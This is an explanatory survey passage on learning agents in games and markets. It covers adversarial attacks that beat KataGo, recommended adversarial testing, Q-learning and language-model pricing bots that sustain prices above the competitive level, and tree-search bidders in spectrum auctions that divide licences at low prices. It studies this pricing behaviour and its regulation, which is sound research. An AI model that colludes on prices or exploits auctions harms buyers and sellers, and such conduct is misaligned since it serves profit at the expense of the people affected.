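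Three games are weak evidence about how even the match was. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 30%, he would have won the series 22% of the time, and if it had been 10%, 3% of the time. The result therefore makes it unlikely that KataGo is much more than two stones stronger than Shin under these conditions, but we can't tell from it whether he would win a longer series.

It is also weak evidence about a game without a handicap. Two stones are worth about 17 or 18 points, and Guancha puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the last game at 99%. Such estimates assume that both players are as strong as the program, and Shin had lost the first game with the same handicap. With perfect play he would almost certainly have won every game, so KataGo could win only if he made mistakes. Self-play mostly trains a program to find the best move against itself, which is a different skill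 from leading a human into mistakes.

People had been beating KataGo with the ring attack for years before PC Gamer called Shin the first human to defeat it. Shin won by good ordinary play. The expert on Wang's team won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, though against an earlier version. A player who exploits a program's weakness can therefore do far better than a much stronger player who doesn't.

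### Whether the programs are still superhuman

KataGo is superhuman in the everyday sense that it beats the best people when they play normally, and Shin's match does not change that. It fails the stricter standard of having no opponent that can beat it reliably. It also fails an intermediate standard, because it makes game-losing mistakes that a competent amateur would avoid.

The test is arguably unfair to programs, because Wang's adversary could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it liked, and nobody can do that to a human champion. A champion who never learned from her losses might also lose repeatedly to an opponent trained on millions of her games, so the result does not show that humans are unexploitable. KataGo's mistake is still a real weakness, since people can carry out the attack with ordinary play and an amateur does not fall for it. Opponents can also study a real program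 this way if many people can download it and it does not change between updates.

Every imperfect player has weaknesses, so finding one proves little. The amount of computing needed to find it is more informative. An attacker that needs as much computing as its victim may simply be a better player, but one that needs 5% as much, and loses to amateurs, is exploiting a specific flaw.

Matches against typical opponents are not enough to test an agent that will act in the world. Testers should freeze the exact version that people will use, with the same amount of search, and train several adversaries against it. The adversaries should start from different points, because Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone trick by starting from an early attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack. Testers should record how often each adversary wins and how much computing it used, and repeat the process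 after every repair. They should also try the successful attacks by hand and against similar programs, to see who could use them without access to the agent.

Testers of an agent that sets prices or negotiates would also have to decide what to reward the adversary for. In Go, the adversary wins only if its victim loses. In a market, a rival seller can earn more without hurting the agent, or lose money itself to hurt the agent, so an adversary trained for its own profit would find different weaknesses from one trained to cause the agent losses. If the agent keeps learning after its release, testing a frozen copy is not enough, because an opponent could also influence what it learns.

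## Learning agents that set prices, from the 1990s

In the late 1990s Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, and his IBM colleague Jeffrey Kephart began applying the methods of game-playing programs to simulated markets. They expected software agents to set many of the prices on the internet and wanted to know what would happen when such agents competed. In many simulations since then, simple learning programs have ended up charging more than the competitive price without being told to. Economists disagree about whether the programs learn to collude or just learn badly.

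### Price wars among simulated sellers

*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes a market in which five sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each buyer will pay up to some amount between 0 and 1 dollar. A quarter of the buyers check one seller, a quarter compare two and half compare all five, so the cheapest seller attracts 65% of buyers.

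The IBM group tried three pricing rules. A best-reply seller sets whatever price earns the most against its rivals' current prices. A hill climber, which uses no information about rivals or buyers, keeps moving its price in one direction until its profit falls, then reverses direction. An equilibrium seller draws its price at random from the equilibrium price distribution of the one-off game. The table gives each seller's profit in dollars per 1,000 buyers.

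| Seller's rule | Among four sellers with the same rule | Among four hill climbers |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 33.7 | 69.0 |
| Hill climbing | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Equilibrium | 12.9 | 53.6 |

If the five sellers formed a cartel and charged 50 cents, each would earn 50 dollars. Sellers that all use hill climbing come closest to that, at 38.7 dollars each, although hill climbing uses the least information of the pricing rules. A single seller that switches to best reply raises its profit to 69 dollars, but if all five switch, each earns 33.7 dollars. Choosing a pricing rule is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the choice of price between two shops.

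Five best-reply sellers undercut each other until the price is about 2 cents. At that point, a seller earns $12.50 either by selling to 65% of the buyers or by charging 50 cents to the 5% who check only that seller. One seller raises its price to 50 cents, the others undercut it, and the price war repeats endlessly.

A best-reply seller ignores what its rivals will do next. Tesauro and Kephart reported in *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998) that even the smallest look-ahead greatly reduced price wars or ended them. Looking further ahead raises a problem, because a seller that models its rival must also model the rival's model of the seller, and so on without end. One of their solutions, also in the journal version, *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies*, was to adapt the fixed-depth minimax search used in chess programs.

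They also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit of each price in each situation. With two sellers, a cartel would earn each of them 125 dollars per 1,000 buyers, and two best-reply sellers earn 89.2 each. A Q-learner facing a best-reply seller earned 108.9. It joined the price war until its rival's price fell below about 20 cents, then dropped its own price to about 4 cents. The rival then did better by jumping back to 50 cents, so the Q-learner gave up some profit for one turn but avoided the least profitable part of the price war. The rival's profit also rose, to 107.6.

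Two Q-learners did better still, earning 125.4 and 117.1 dollars, a combined 97% of what a cartel would earn. Their prices never fell below 44 cents. Because each was learning while the other changed, they were not guaranteed to settle. They usually reached matching policies when they gave little weight to future profits. With more weight on future profits, one seller gained a lasting advantage and the estimates kept fluctuating slightly. Kephart and Tesauro (2000) call this pseudo-convergence in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*. With three or more sellers, the table of estimates became too large. Sridharan and Tesauro, in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*, replaced it with regression trees, which estimate a value by sorting cases through a series of simple tests.

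### Two Q-learners in a standard market

The study that brought these experiments to the attention of competition authorities came two decades later. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning sellers in a market model that economists often use in empirical work. The sellers set prices at the same time, period after period, and cannot communicate. Their products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges slightly more loses only some of its customers. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

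q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The number μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products are. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)·q₁.

| Both sellers charge | Customers who buy | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473, the equilibrium of a single period | 94% | 0.223 |
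| 1.78 | 83% | 0.323 |
| 1.925, the price a monopolist would choose | 73% | 0.337 |

Q-learning needs a finite list of prices, so each seller chooses from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the prices that both sellers charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and with 15 prices to choose from in each, the seller keeps 3,375 estimates. After charging price p in situation s, earning profit π and reaching situation s′, it changes one of them:

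new Q(s, p) = (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·(π + δ·max Q(s′, p′))

The maximum is the highest estimate for any price in the new situation. The discount factor δ = 0.95 sets how much future profit counts, and α = 0.15 sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.32 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2) ≈ 6.03.

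In period t each seller charges a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. With β = 0.000004, it experiments 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. Random choices alone test each of the 3,375 combinations of situation and price about 20 times. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods. Sessions took 850,000 periods on average when experiments faded somewhat faster, and several million when the sellers experimented most. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

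### The profit gain

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_monopoly − π_Nash)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning has ended. Δ is 0 if the sellers earn what they would in the one-period equilibrium, and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist selling both products. In the baseline, the average profit gain Δ was 85%. Using the profits from the table, that is 0.32 per seller, since (0.320 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85. If both sellers charge 1.78, which was a common result, buyers pay 21% more than at the one-period equilibrium, and 83% of customers buy instead of 94%.

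The result held up under many changes. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, although these sellers had to learn about many more situations with the same amount of experimenting. It fell below 60% when another seller entered and left the market at random.

High prices alone do not show that sellers are colluding, since the sellers could have failed to discover that a lower price is more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that make collusion possible. Sellers without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their profit gain was small. Sellers that give future profits little weight have no reason to pass up a quick gain, and at δ = 0.35 the profit gain was 16%. The sellers could evidently learn to set nearly competitive prices when competitive pricing was the only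 equilibrium.

### What happens after a price cut

The team then tested how the trained sellers respond to undercutting. They forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that maximized its profit in that period, and then let both sellers follow their learned policies. If both sellers have been charging 1.78, the best cut is to 1.62, which raises the seller's profit for that period from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, and the seller that had undercut it charged slightly more. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so even one period of low prices costs the seller more than twice what it gained.

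After one seller cut its price, prices fell and then gradually returned to their earlier level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. This drop and gradual return became the main evidence that the programs had learned to collude in the economist's sense, meaning that each seller keeps its price high because undercutting would bring a costly response. In about half of the sessions, each seller's policy was a best response to the other's in the situations that arose.

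### Collusion or a failure to learn

Several economists have offered a simpler explanation for the high prices. Suppose learning programs set the prices of the two shops in the Prisoner's Dilemma example and happen to raise and lower them together. Each program earns 50 dollars when it prices high and 30 when it prices low, so both learn to favor the high price without any threat, and neither learns that undercutting would earn 60. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026).

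John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that high prices can depend on the learning rule. Their sellers care only about current profit. If the sellers also work out, after each period, what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, prices fall to the competitive level. In the example, a shop that did this would see the 60 dollars straight away. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute the high prices to insufficient exploration, and Karsten Hansen and colleagues got high prices from learners that could not respond to a price cut.

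Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that the programs Asker's team studied explore mechanically, whereas theirs explore at random. A mechanical explorer starts with very high estimates for every price. Each price it tries earns less than estimated, so it moves on to the next, and it may stop on a high price without having tested the others properly. The team calls this collusion spurious and says that random exploration produces genuine collusion. Their tests without memory and with impatient sellers support this claim, since spontaneous coupling would not need memory. But Arnoud den Boer and colleagues have shown that prices can drop and return after a price cut even when the sellers' policies are not in equilibrium.

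### An audit of the price response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the price response more thoroughly in October 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market for two million periods, then switched learning off. The average price was about 1.775, which corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 86%. The same response to a forced price cut appeared, and in 92% of pairs a one-period cut was not profitable.

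They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price to about 1.51 on average, much as it did after an undercut, and prices then returned to their earlier levels. A policy that punishes any departure from an agreed price might do this too, so the test alone does not rule out punishment. In 914 of the pairs, however, the two policies lead back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so prices would have returned after any disturbance, whether or not either seller stood to gain from it. Even pairs of sellers with random estimates returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though they took 14 periods on average instead of 5.

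Another test paired each trained seller with a scripted rival that keeps its price high until the trained seller undercuts it, then keeps its price low forever. A seller that had learned to value cooperation should keep its price unchanged, but 77% of the trained sellers undercut the rival within four periods.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan against each trained rival. A computer can do this exactly because there are only 225 situations and the rival no longer learns. The best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's own policy, and both sellers were already playing a best response in only one pair. The earlier test covered a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy, while the best plan can keep exploiting the rival's predictable reactions for as long as that is profitable. The researchers conclude that the sellers keep prices high because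 they never try the more profitable plans.

The main training runs stopped after a fixed time, whether or not the policies had settled. Five pairs trained until they settled still left a gain of 10.4%, which supports the same conclusion, but the sample is very small. The calculation also assumes complete knowledge of the rival's policy, which a real competitor would have to discover through costly experiments. The audit is strong evidence that these sellers have not learned a general rule for enforcing high prices. They do face some deterrent, though, because the most obvious deviation loses money.

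Buyers pay the higher price under either explanation, but regulators may need a different remedy for each. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and these programs make no agreements. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. If the high prices depend on two particular programs having trained together, an authority could also disrupt those prices by changing which programs compete with each other.

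### New partners and a shorter time

Calvano and colleagues paired sellers trained in different sessions and let them keep learning without random experiments. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same initial drop with learning switched off. The average price fell to about 1.53, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 22%.

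Hanabi agents had the same problem with partners from other training runs. Calvano and colleagues contrast their sellers with AlphaGo, which could use almost everything it had learned in self-play when it faced a new opponent.

Training time is another reason to doubt that these results apply to real markets. If prices change every hour, a million periods take 114 years. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but the results of pairing programs with new rivals suggest that they would lose much of what they had learned.

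Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, which learns faster than Q-learning. It uses neural networks, so each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates one table cell at a time. It can choose any price in the range, and it learns how much to experiment in each situation. After 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%, with individual runs between 10% and 60%. In 36% of tests, a one-period price cut was not profitable.

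That is much faster than Q-learning, but the evidence for collusion is weaker. Sellers that priced at random would have a profit gain of about 40%, so the average alone is weak evidence of collusion. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of price cuts were already unprofitable, so unprofitable price cuts are not a reliable sign that sellers have learned to punish undercutting. Frick finds that some runs combine high prices with a clear response to undercutting. Profitable price cuts usually gained the seller very little. He also tried PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five. It reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever the rival did, which a rival could easily exploit.

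Firms would also choose which program to use, and a rational firm might avoid one that others can exploit. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang studied this choice with a meta-game in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026). They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and grouped the resulting policies by how well they colluded with their partners and how well they did against a best response. In the meta-game, each firm picks a kind of policy and how fast it will keep learning. The programs then play 10,000 rounds against programs they did not train with, which is about three and a half months if prices change every 15 minutes.

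With equal costs, the firms' choices led to a profit gain of about 70% in one equilibrium and 50% in another. Collusion can therefore arise within a few months between programs that have not interacted before, if both firms expect it. When one seller's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost seller chose competitive pricing policies that hardly adapt, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% with an even larger difference in costs, but their sellers always used identical learning settings. Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows the other's cost and picks from a short list of strategies, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between equal and unequal costs.

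Prices can stay high for a long time even when the programs are certain to end up competing. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, let two firms choose how quickly their programs move towards the more profitable price. In one example, each firm earns 8 if both price high and −1 if both price low, while a firm that undercuts earns 9 and leaves its rival with −3. Pricing low therefore gains 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one, so a firm that cuts its price faster gives its rival a stronger reason to cut too. If the rival's speed is 1, the firm's best speed is about 0.91. The team proved that in some markets of this type, both firms choosing slow programs is an equilibrium, and the slow programs prolong the period of high prices.

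### Petrol stations and human managers

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied as the stations adopted pricing software. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors both adopted it, and did not change significantly when only one did. If the software simply set better prices, it should also have helped stations that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition between its users. The study does not show how, because firms rarely reveal how their pricing software works. The million hourly periods in the simulations would take more than a century, so either the stations' programs learn differently or something else raised the margins.

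Prices can also rise without firms learning to collude. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices rise for everyone when some sellers can change theirs faster than others, according to Jun Yeong Lee's study of language-model sellers, described below.

An experiment with people shows how the effect can reverse. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants play competing firms. Buyers would pay up to 4. A Q-learning program had learned to charge 4, drop to 1 if undercut, and return to 4 once both sellers had charged 1. Some participants could let the program set their prices for a whole game, some could use it only for advice, and some had no program.

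Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the game and the group, and adoption fell as they gained experience. By the last of five games, prices were lower in both groups with access to the program than in the group without it. Participants undercut the program's price and overrode its advice, which made the program less attractive to others. A collusive program can therefore raise prices when every seller uses it and lower them when people decide for themselves whether to use it. This fits the finding that adoption by a single petrol station changed little.

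### Language models as sellers

Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's market. They told it to maximize long-run profit and gave it a record of recent periods. GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, while Q-learning, which starts from random prices, needs hundreds of thousands. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. The models' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars, though such plans may not describe what actually produced a price.

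These experiments had used the same model for every seller. Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four different models in a four-seller version of the market. Each came from its company's cheapest tier, with reasoning set to the lowest level. Lee ran every market 20 times for 200 periods. The single-period equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20, but a seller that undercuts to 1.50 earns 0.34 while the others drop to 0.08. Undercutting is therefore much more tempting than with two sellers.

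| Model used by all four sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | none |

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so it lost customers and profit. A low profit gain can therefore result from prices that are too low or too high, so Lee also reports prices to tell the two apart.

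Mixing the models did not reduce collusion overall. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the same models' single-model markets. Markets with Claude, which opened lower and followed its rivals down, were less collusive. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

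Gemini raised prices in mixed markets but did not profit the most. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept the price up while its rivals charged a few cents less, and once the market had settled, it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This is a problem for any law that would hold the seller who raises prices responsible, because other sellers can profit more from the increase.

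The four models were small and had almost no time to reason, so the results are weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They are better evidence that sellers can keep prices high without having trained together. Luo and colleagues also found that language models with a more collusive history before the test tended to return to high prices after a rival exploited them.

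### Learning to price without search

A stronger Go program harms only its opponent, but when two pricing programs get better at earning profit, both sellers can gain while buyers pay more. The profit gain measures the sellers' success, so a score of 85% means that the programs have done their task well at their customers' expense.

Most of these sellers also set prices without search. A trained Q-learner looks up the current situation in its table and charges the price with the highest estimate, and Frick's programs take their price from a network in one step. To search, a pricing program would have to learn or guess its customers' demand and its rival's next price, because it has no exact rules to search with, as AlphaZero does. Tesauro and Kephart could adapt minimax search because they had written the simulated market themselves.

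Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's best plan gained 17.5%, which gives some idea of what planning could add for a seller that knew its rival's policy and could count on it not to change. In IBM's markets, a Q-learner that planned beyond the current turn earned more by ending a price war early, which also raised its rival's profit. A seller that plans to exploit a rival's high price would instead offer buyers a lower one, at least for a while. Better planning can therefore raise or lower prices.

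## Learning agents in auctions, negotiations and tax design, from 2017

Unlike most markets, auctions have written rules, so a program that can guess what the other bidders want can simulate the coming rounds much as it would in Go. Researchers have used tree search to bid in auctions and to set auction terms, and learning agents to compare auction rules, bargain with people and design taxes.

### Two traps in spectrum auctions

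Governments sell radio frequencies to mobile operators, often through a simultaneous ascending auction. The United States introduced the format in 1994, and Germany, Italy and other countries have used it for 5G licences. All the licences are on sale at once, and in each round bidders choose which to bid on without seeing each other's choices. The highest bidder on a licence becomes its provisional winner, and a random draw settles ties. Everyone then sees the new prices. The auction ends when a round brings no new bids, and the provisional winners pay what they bid. To stop bidders from holding back, an activity rule prevents them from increasing the number of licences they hold or bid on from one round to the next.

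*Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux, 2023) gives the example of Italy's 2018 auction, in which five companies competed for 12 licences over 171 rounds. Even a simplified version without the activity rule could unfold in at least 10^2470 ways.

The first problem is exposure, which means winning only part of a bundle or paying too much to complete it. Suppose bidder A wants one of two licences and values either at 12. Bidder B needs both, and values the pair at 20 but either one alone at nothing. Each new bid raises a price by 1, and both bidders use straightforward bidding, which means they always bid for whatever looks most profitable at current prices.

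A bids on the cheaper licence whenever it holds none, and B keeps outbidding it. At some point B may hold one licence at a price of 10 while A holds the other at 10. B can no longer make a profit, but it would lose 10 by stopping and only 1 by buying the second licence for 11. So B bids 11, A bids on the first licence, and the same thing happens again. A gives up when a licence would cost it 12. B ends up paying 22 or 23 for licences worth 20, depending on how the first tie is broken.

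The second trap is that bidding for more licences raises the price of all of them. Suppose two licences are each worth 10 to both C and D, and D has a budget of 8. D bids on the cheaper licence whenever it holds none. If C competes for both, it drives both prices up to about 8 and earns about 20 − 16 = 4. If it lets D have one, prices stay near zero and C earns about 10. If D's budget were 3, competing for both would earn C about 14. C should compete for both only if D's budget is below 5.

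### Tree search for bidders

B could avoid its loss by predicting the closing prices before it bids. Pacaud and colleagues compute a prediction as follows:

1. Start by predicting a price of zero for every licence.
2. Simulate the auction many times. In the simulations, each bidder goes for the bundle that would earn it the most at the predicted prices, or at current prices where those are higher.
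3. Average the closing prices into the prediction, giving every round of simulations equal weight, and go back to step 2.

In the example with A and B, the first simulations close at 11.5 and 11 on average. At those prices B would lose money, so in the next simulations it stays out and A gets one licence for 1. The averaged prediction falls to 5.75 and 6, so B bids again. The prediction settles at 10 and 10, where B has nothing to gain and does not bid. The researchers saw the method converge in every auction they tried, but they have not proved it always does.

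Their bidding program runs a simultaneous-move tree search, in which each step down the tree is a whole round. Each simulated bidder picks its bids by its own upper-confidence score. Profits have no fixed range, so the program scales the exploration bonus to the results so far. Each bidder can pass or bid on one of the 19 bundles with the highest predicted profits. In the playouts, bidders follow the price prediction with a little random noise, because bidders who choose at random almost never all pass, so prices climb to absurd levels.

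An operator takes part in only a few such auctions, so it cannot count on gains in others to offset a large loss. The program therefore multiplies losses by a constant, which was 8 in the main tests.

The team ran 1,000 random auctions with four bidders and 11 licences, giving each program 150 seconds per decision. The table compares auctions in which all four bidders used the same policy, with results scaled so that the new search's results equal 1.

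| Policy of all four bidders | Profit per bidder | Price per licence won |
|---|---|---|
| New tree search | 1 | 1 |
| The team's earlier tree search | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Prices predicted from estimated supply and demand | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Prices predicted to match the outcomes they produce | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| Straightforward bidding | below zero | 2.98 |

Bidders who relied on estimated supply and demand paid the least, but they left 28% of the licences unsold. They were also easy to exploit. When one of the four switched to the new search, its profit rose from 10.8 to 21.5. The search seldom fell into the first trap, and it lost money in 4.4% of auctions against straightforward bidders.

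Pacaud and colleagues report that all bidders using the search is an equilibrium, but only when bidders must choose among the five policies in the table. They did not train an adversary against the program, so the result does not show that it would be hard to exploit. The program also knew every rival's values and budget. Much of its profit comes at the government's expense, since four bidders using the search pay about a third of what straightforward bidders pay. They divide the licences at low prices without communicating, much as some pricing programs keep prices high.

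The same three researchers removed the assumption of full knowledge in *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information* (2024). A bidder now knows only a range of possible values and budgets for each rival. In each round, the bidder adds up a rival's bids and provisional wins to narrow the budget range, since nobody can bid more than their budget. If a rival's budget could be anything from 10 to 40 and the rival has committed 25, the range narrows to 25 to 40.

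They tested three forms of determinization, which means guessing the hidden information before searching. The first replaces each rival with an average one, the second searches nine separate trees and combines their results by majority vote, and the third grows a single tree and makes a new guess for each simulation. All three earned more than the price-prediction policies in auctions with three bidders and nine licences. Switching between them never raised a bidder's expected profit by more than 6%, so searching against an average rival did nearly as well as the other two.

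A bidder always gained by switching to a version of the program that could see its rivals' true values and budgets. When all bidders used the same search, they paid higher prices the less they knew about each other. In its guesses, the program assumes that rivals know the bidder's own values, so it cannot plan to mislead them.

### Reserve prices in search advertising

Tree search can also help the auctioneer. Search engines auction advertising positions when someone types a query, and each winner pays roughly the next-highest bid. The engine also sets a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. If two advertisers bid 5 and 2 for one position, the winner pays 2 without a reserve price and 4 with a reserve price of 4. But if the bids are 3 and 2, the same reserve price prevents a sale.

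Reserve prices also affect how advertisers bid later. In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2017) used Monte Carlo tree search to set reserve prices with these later bids in mind. They trained a neural network for each major advertiser on eight months of bidding data from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, to predict the advertiser's bids for the next day from its recent bids and results, such as clicks and payments. The search used these networks as its simulator. It could raise or lower each reserve price by 5% or leave it unchanged, and it looked five steps ahead.

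The team decided against training a deep network to set the prices because it would depend heavily on the model of bidder behaviour used in training, and advertisers come and go constantly. A search can use the latest bidder models each time it runs. The team also had no reasonable estimates of long-run payoffs to start from.

In 120-day simulations of 400 search terms, daily search earned more than Baidu's existing reserve prices, fixed prices, and a simple rule that nudges one price at a time and keeps changes that help. When the search could change prices only every three days, it did about as well as the simple rule. Another policy set the best reserve price for the current bids and then kept it. Its revenue jumped on the first day, then fell steeply as the simulated advertisers adjusted.

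All of this revenue is simulated, and the search's planning relied on the same kind of bidder model that produced the results. Baidu's past reserve prices had also been moderate, so the data contained little evidence of how advertisers respond to high ones. The experiment is better evidence that a seller should plan for bidders' reactions than of how much Baidu would have gained.

### Learning an auction's equilibrium

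In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, a lower bid means a larger profit but a smaller chance of winning. The best bid depends on how the other bidders bid. For two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the exact equilibrium is for each to bid half her value. Someone with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80% of the time and earns 0.32 on average. For auctions of bundles, economists have found exact equilibria in only a few cases.

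Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, including Martin Bichler, used neural networks to find equilibria by self-play in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021). Each bidder's network takes her values as input and returns her bids. Neural networks normally learn by following the slope of the payoff, but this fails in an auction. A losing bidder earns nothing whether she bids slightly more or slightly less, so the slope is zero. A winner would have earned more with a slightly lower bid, so following the slope lowers bids until everyone bids zero.

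Their method, neural pseudogradient ascent, avoids this by measuring average profits over many auctions:

1. Make many copies of a bidder's network and add small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Let every copy bid in a large number of simulated auctions and record its average profit.
3. Move the original weights in the direction of the changes that earned more.
4. Do the same for all the bidders, and repeat.

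A copy that bids slightly more wins a few auctions that the original would have lost, and this changes its average payoff. The method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in general, but the team gives a condition under which it does. In their experiments, it found the equilibrium in every case where one was already known from theory.

Where theory gives no answer, researchers measure how much each bidder could gain by switching to a best response. In the example with two bidders, someone with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.5 always wins and earns 0.3, which is 0.02 less than the best bid would earn on average. A check that tries only some alternatives may miss the best one, as with adversaries in Go.

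*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that the method had also found equilibria in markets with many buyers and sellers and in auctions where some bidders are stronger than others. It extends equilibrium learning from single auctions to sequences of auctions, where early results affect later bids.

### What learning agents revealed about an auction rule

d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used learned equilibria to compare two versions of a rule. They studied clock auctions, another format for selling spectrum. The auctioneer announces prices, bidders say how many licences of each type they want, and the price of anything in excess demand rises. To keep licences from going unsold, the auctioneer refuses requests that would take demand below supply.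 The researchers asked how it should choose among requests when several bidders want to drop licences at once.

In their test, two bidders compete for four small licences and one large one. A small licence has 60% of the bandwidth of the large one. Each bidder has been bidding for three small licences, whose price has risen to 7.72 million dollars each. That is 12.9 million for the same bandwidth as the large licence, which costs 12 million. Both bidders may therefore want to swap two small licences for the large one. Together they would drop four small licences, but demand exceeds supply by only two, so the auctioneer can allow only two of the drops.

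Under the rule actually used, the auctioneer picks a bidder at random and grants that bidder's whole request, so one bidder makes the swap and the other keeps three small licences. Under the alternative, the auctioneer puts the four requested drops in random order and grants the first two. Two times in three, this takes one licence from each bidder, cutting each from 1.8 units of bandwidth to 1.2. The activity rule does not let bidders go above their earlier total, so neither can add the large licence and both end up with less than they had.

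The researchers ran two learning algorithms, PPO and a sampling version of counterfactual regret minimization, 1,000 times in total. Opponents made a random move 1% of the time during training, which discouraged policies that depend on perfect coordination. After training, each bidder always took its most probable action, which made it feasible to compute exact best responses. In 904 runs, no bidder could gain by switching strategies. The researchers discarded 24 runs in which the bidders' possible gains totaled more than 0.1.

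When bidders were uncertain enough about each other's values, the alternative rule could lead to longer auctions with more revenue for the seller, because bidders learned to avoid swapping at the same time and kept competing. It could also give the licences to bidders who valued them less. In simulations with straightforward bidders, the alternative looked worse for revenue because those bidders ignored the danger of swapping at the same time and often left a licence unsold. An auctioneer who tested the rule on bidders that never adapt would have drawn the wrong conclusion for this game.

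With three bidders and one more small licence, however, the existing rule led to longer auctions and more revenue. The rules' effects therefore depend on the number of bidders, and real spectrum auctions can have dozens. The researchers could verify only 46 of the 100 regret-minimization runs within their time limit, but all 46 were at or very near equilibrium. PPO did not reliably find equilibria.

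d'Eon and colleagues do not expect companies to let such programs bid unsupervised when billions are at stake. They see them as a way to compare rules and to help human bidders prepare. Work on similar auctions continues, and *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies learning to making them faster.

### Negotiating with people

Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019) explain in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* why standard tree search does not fit negotiation. Both sides can gain from a deal, neither knows what the other wants, and a price can take any value, so there may be infinitely many possible offers. Their agent, designed for companies that sell unpaid invoices for cash, predicts the other side's next offers and estimates its preferences from past ones. None of the three existing agents they tested beat it.

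Li, Lanctot and colleagues tested their agents on people in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players split a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. They take turns making up to ten offers, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

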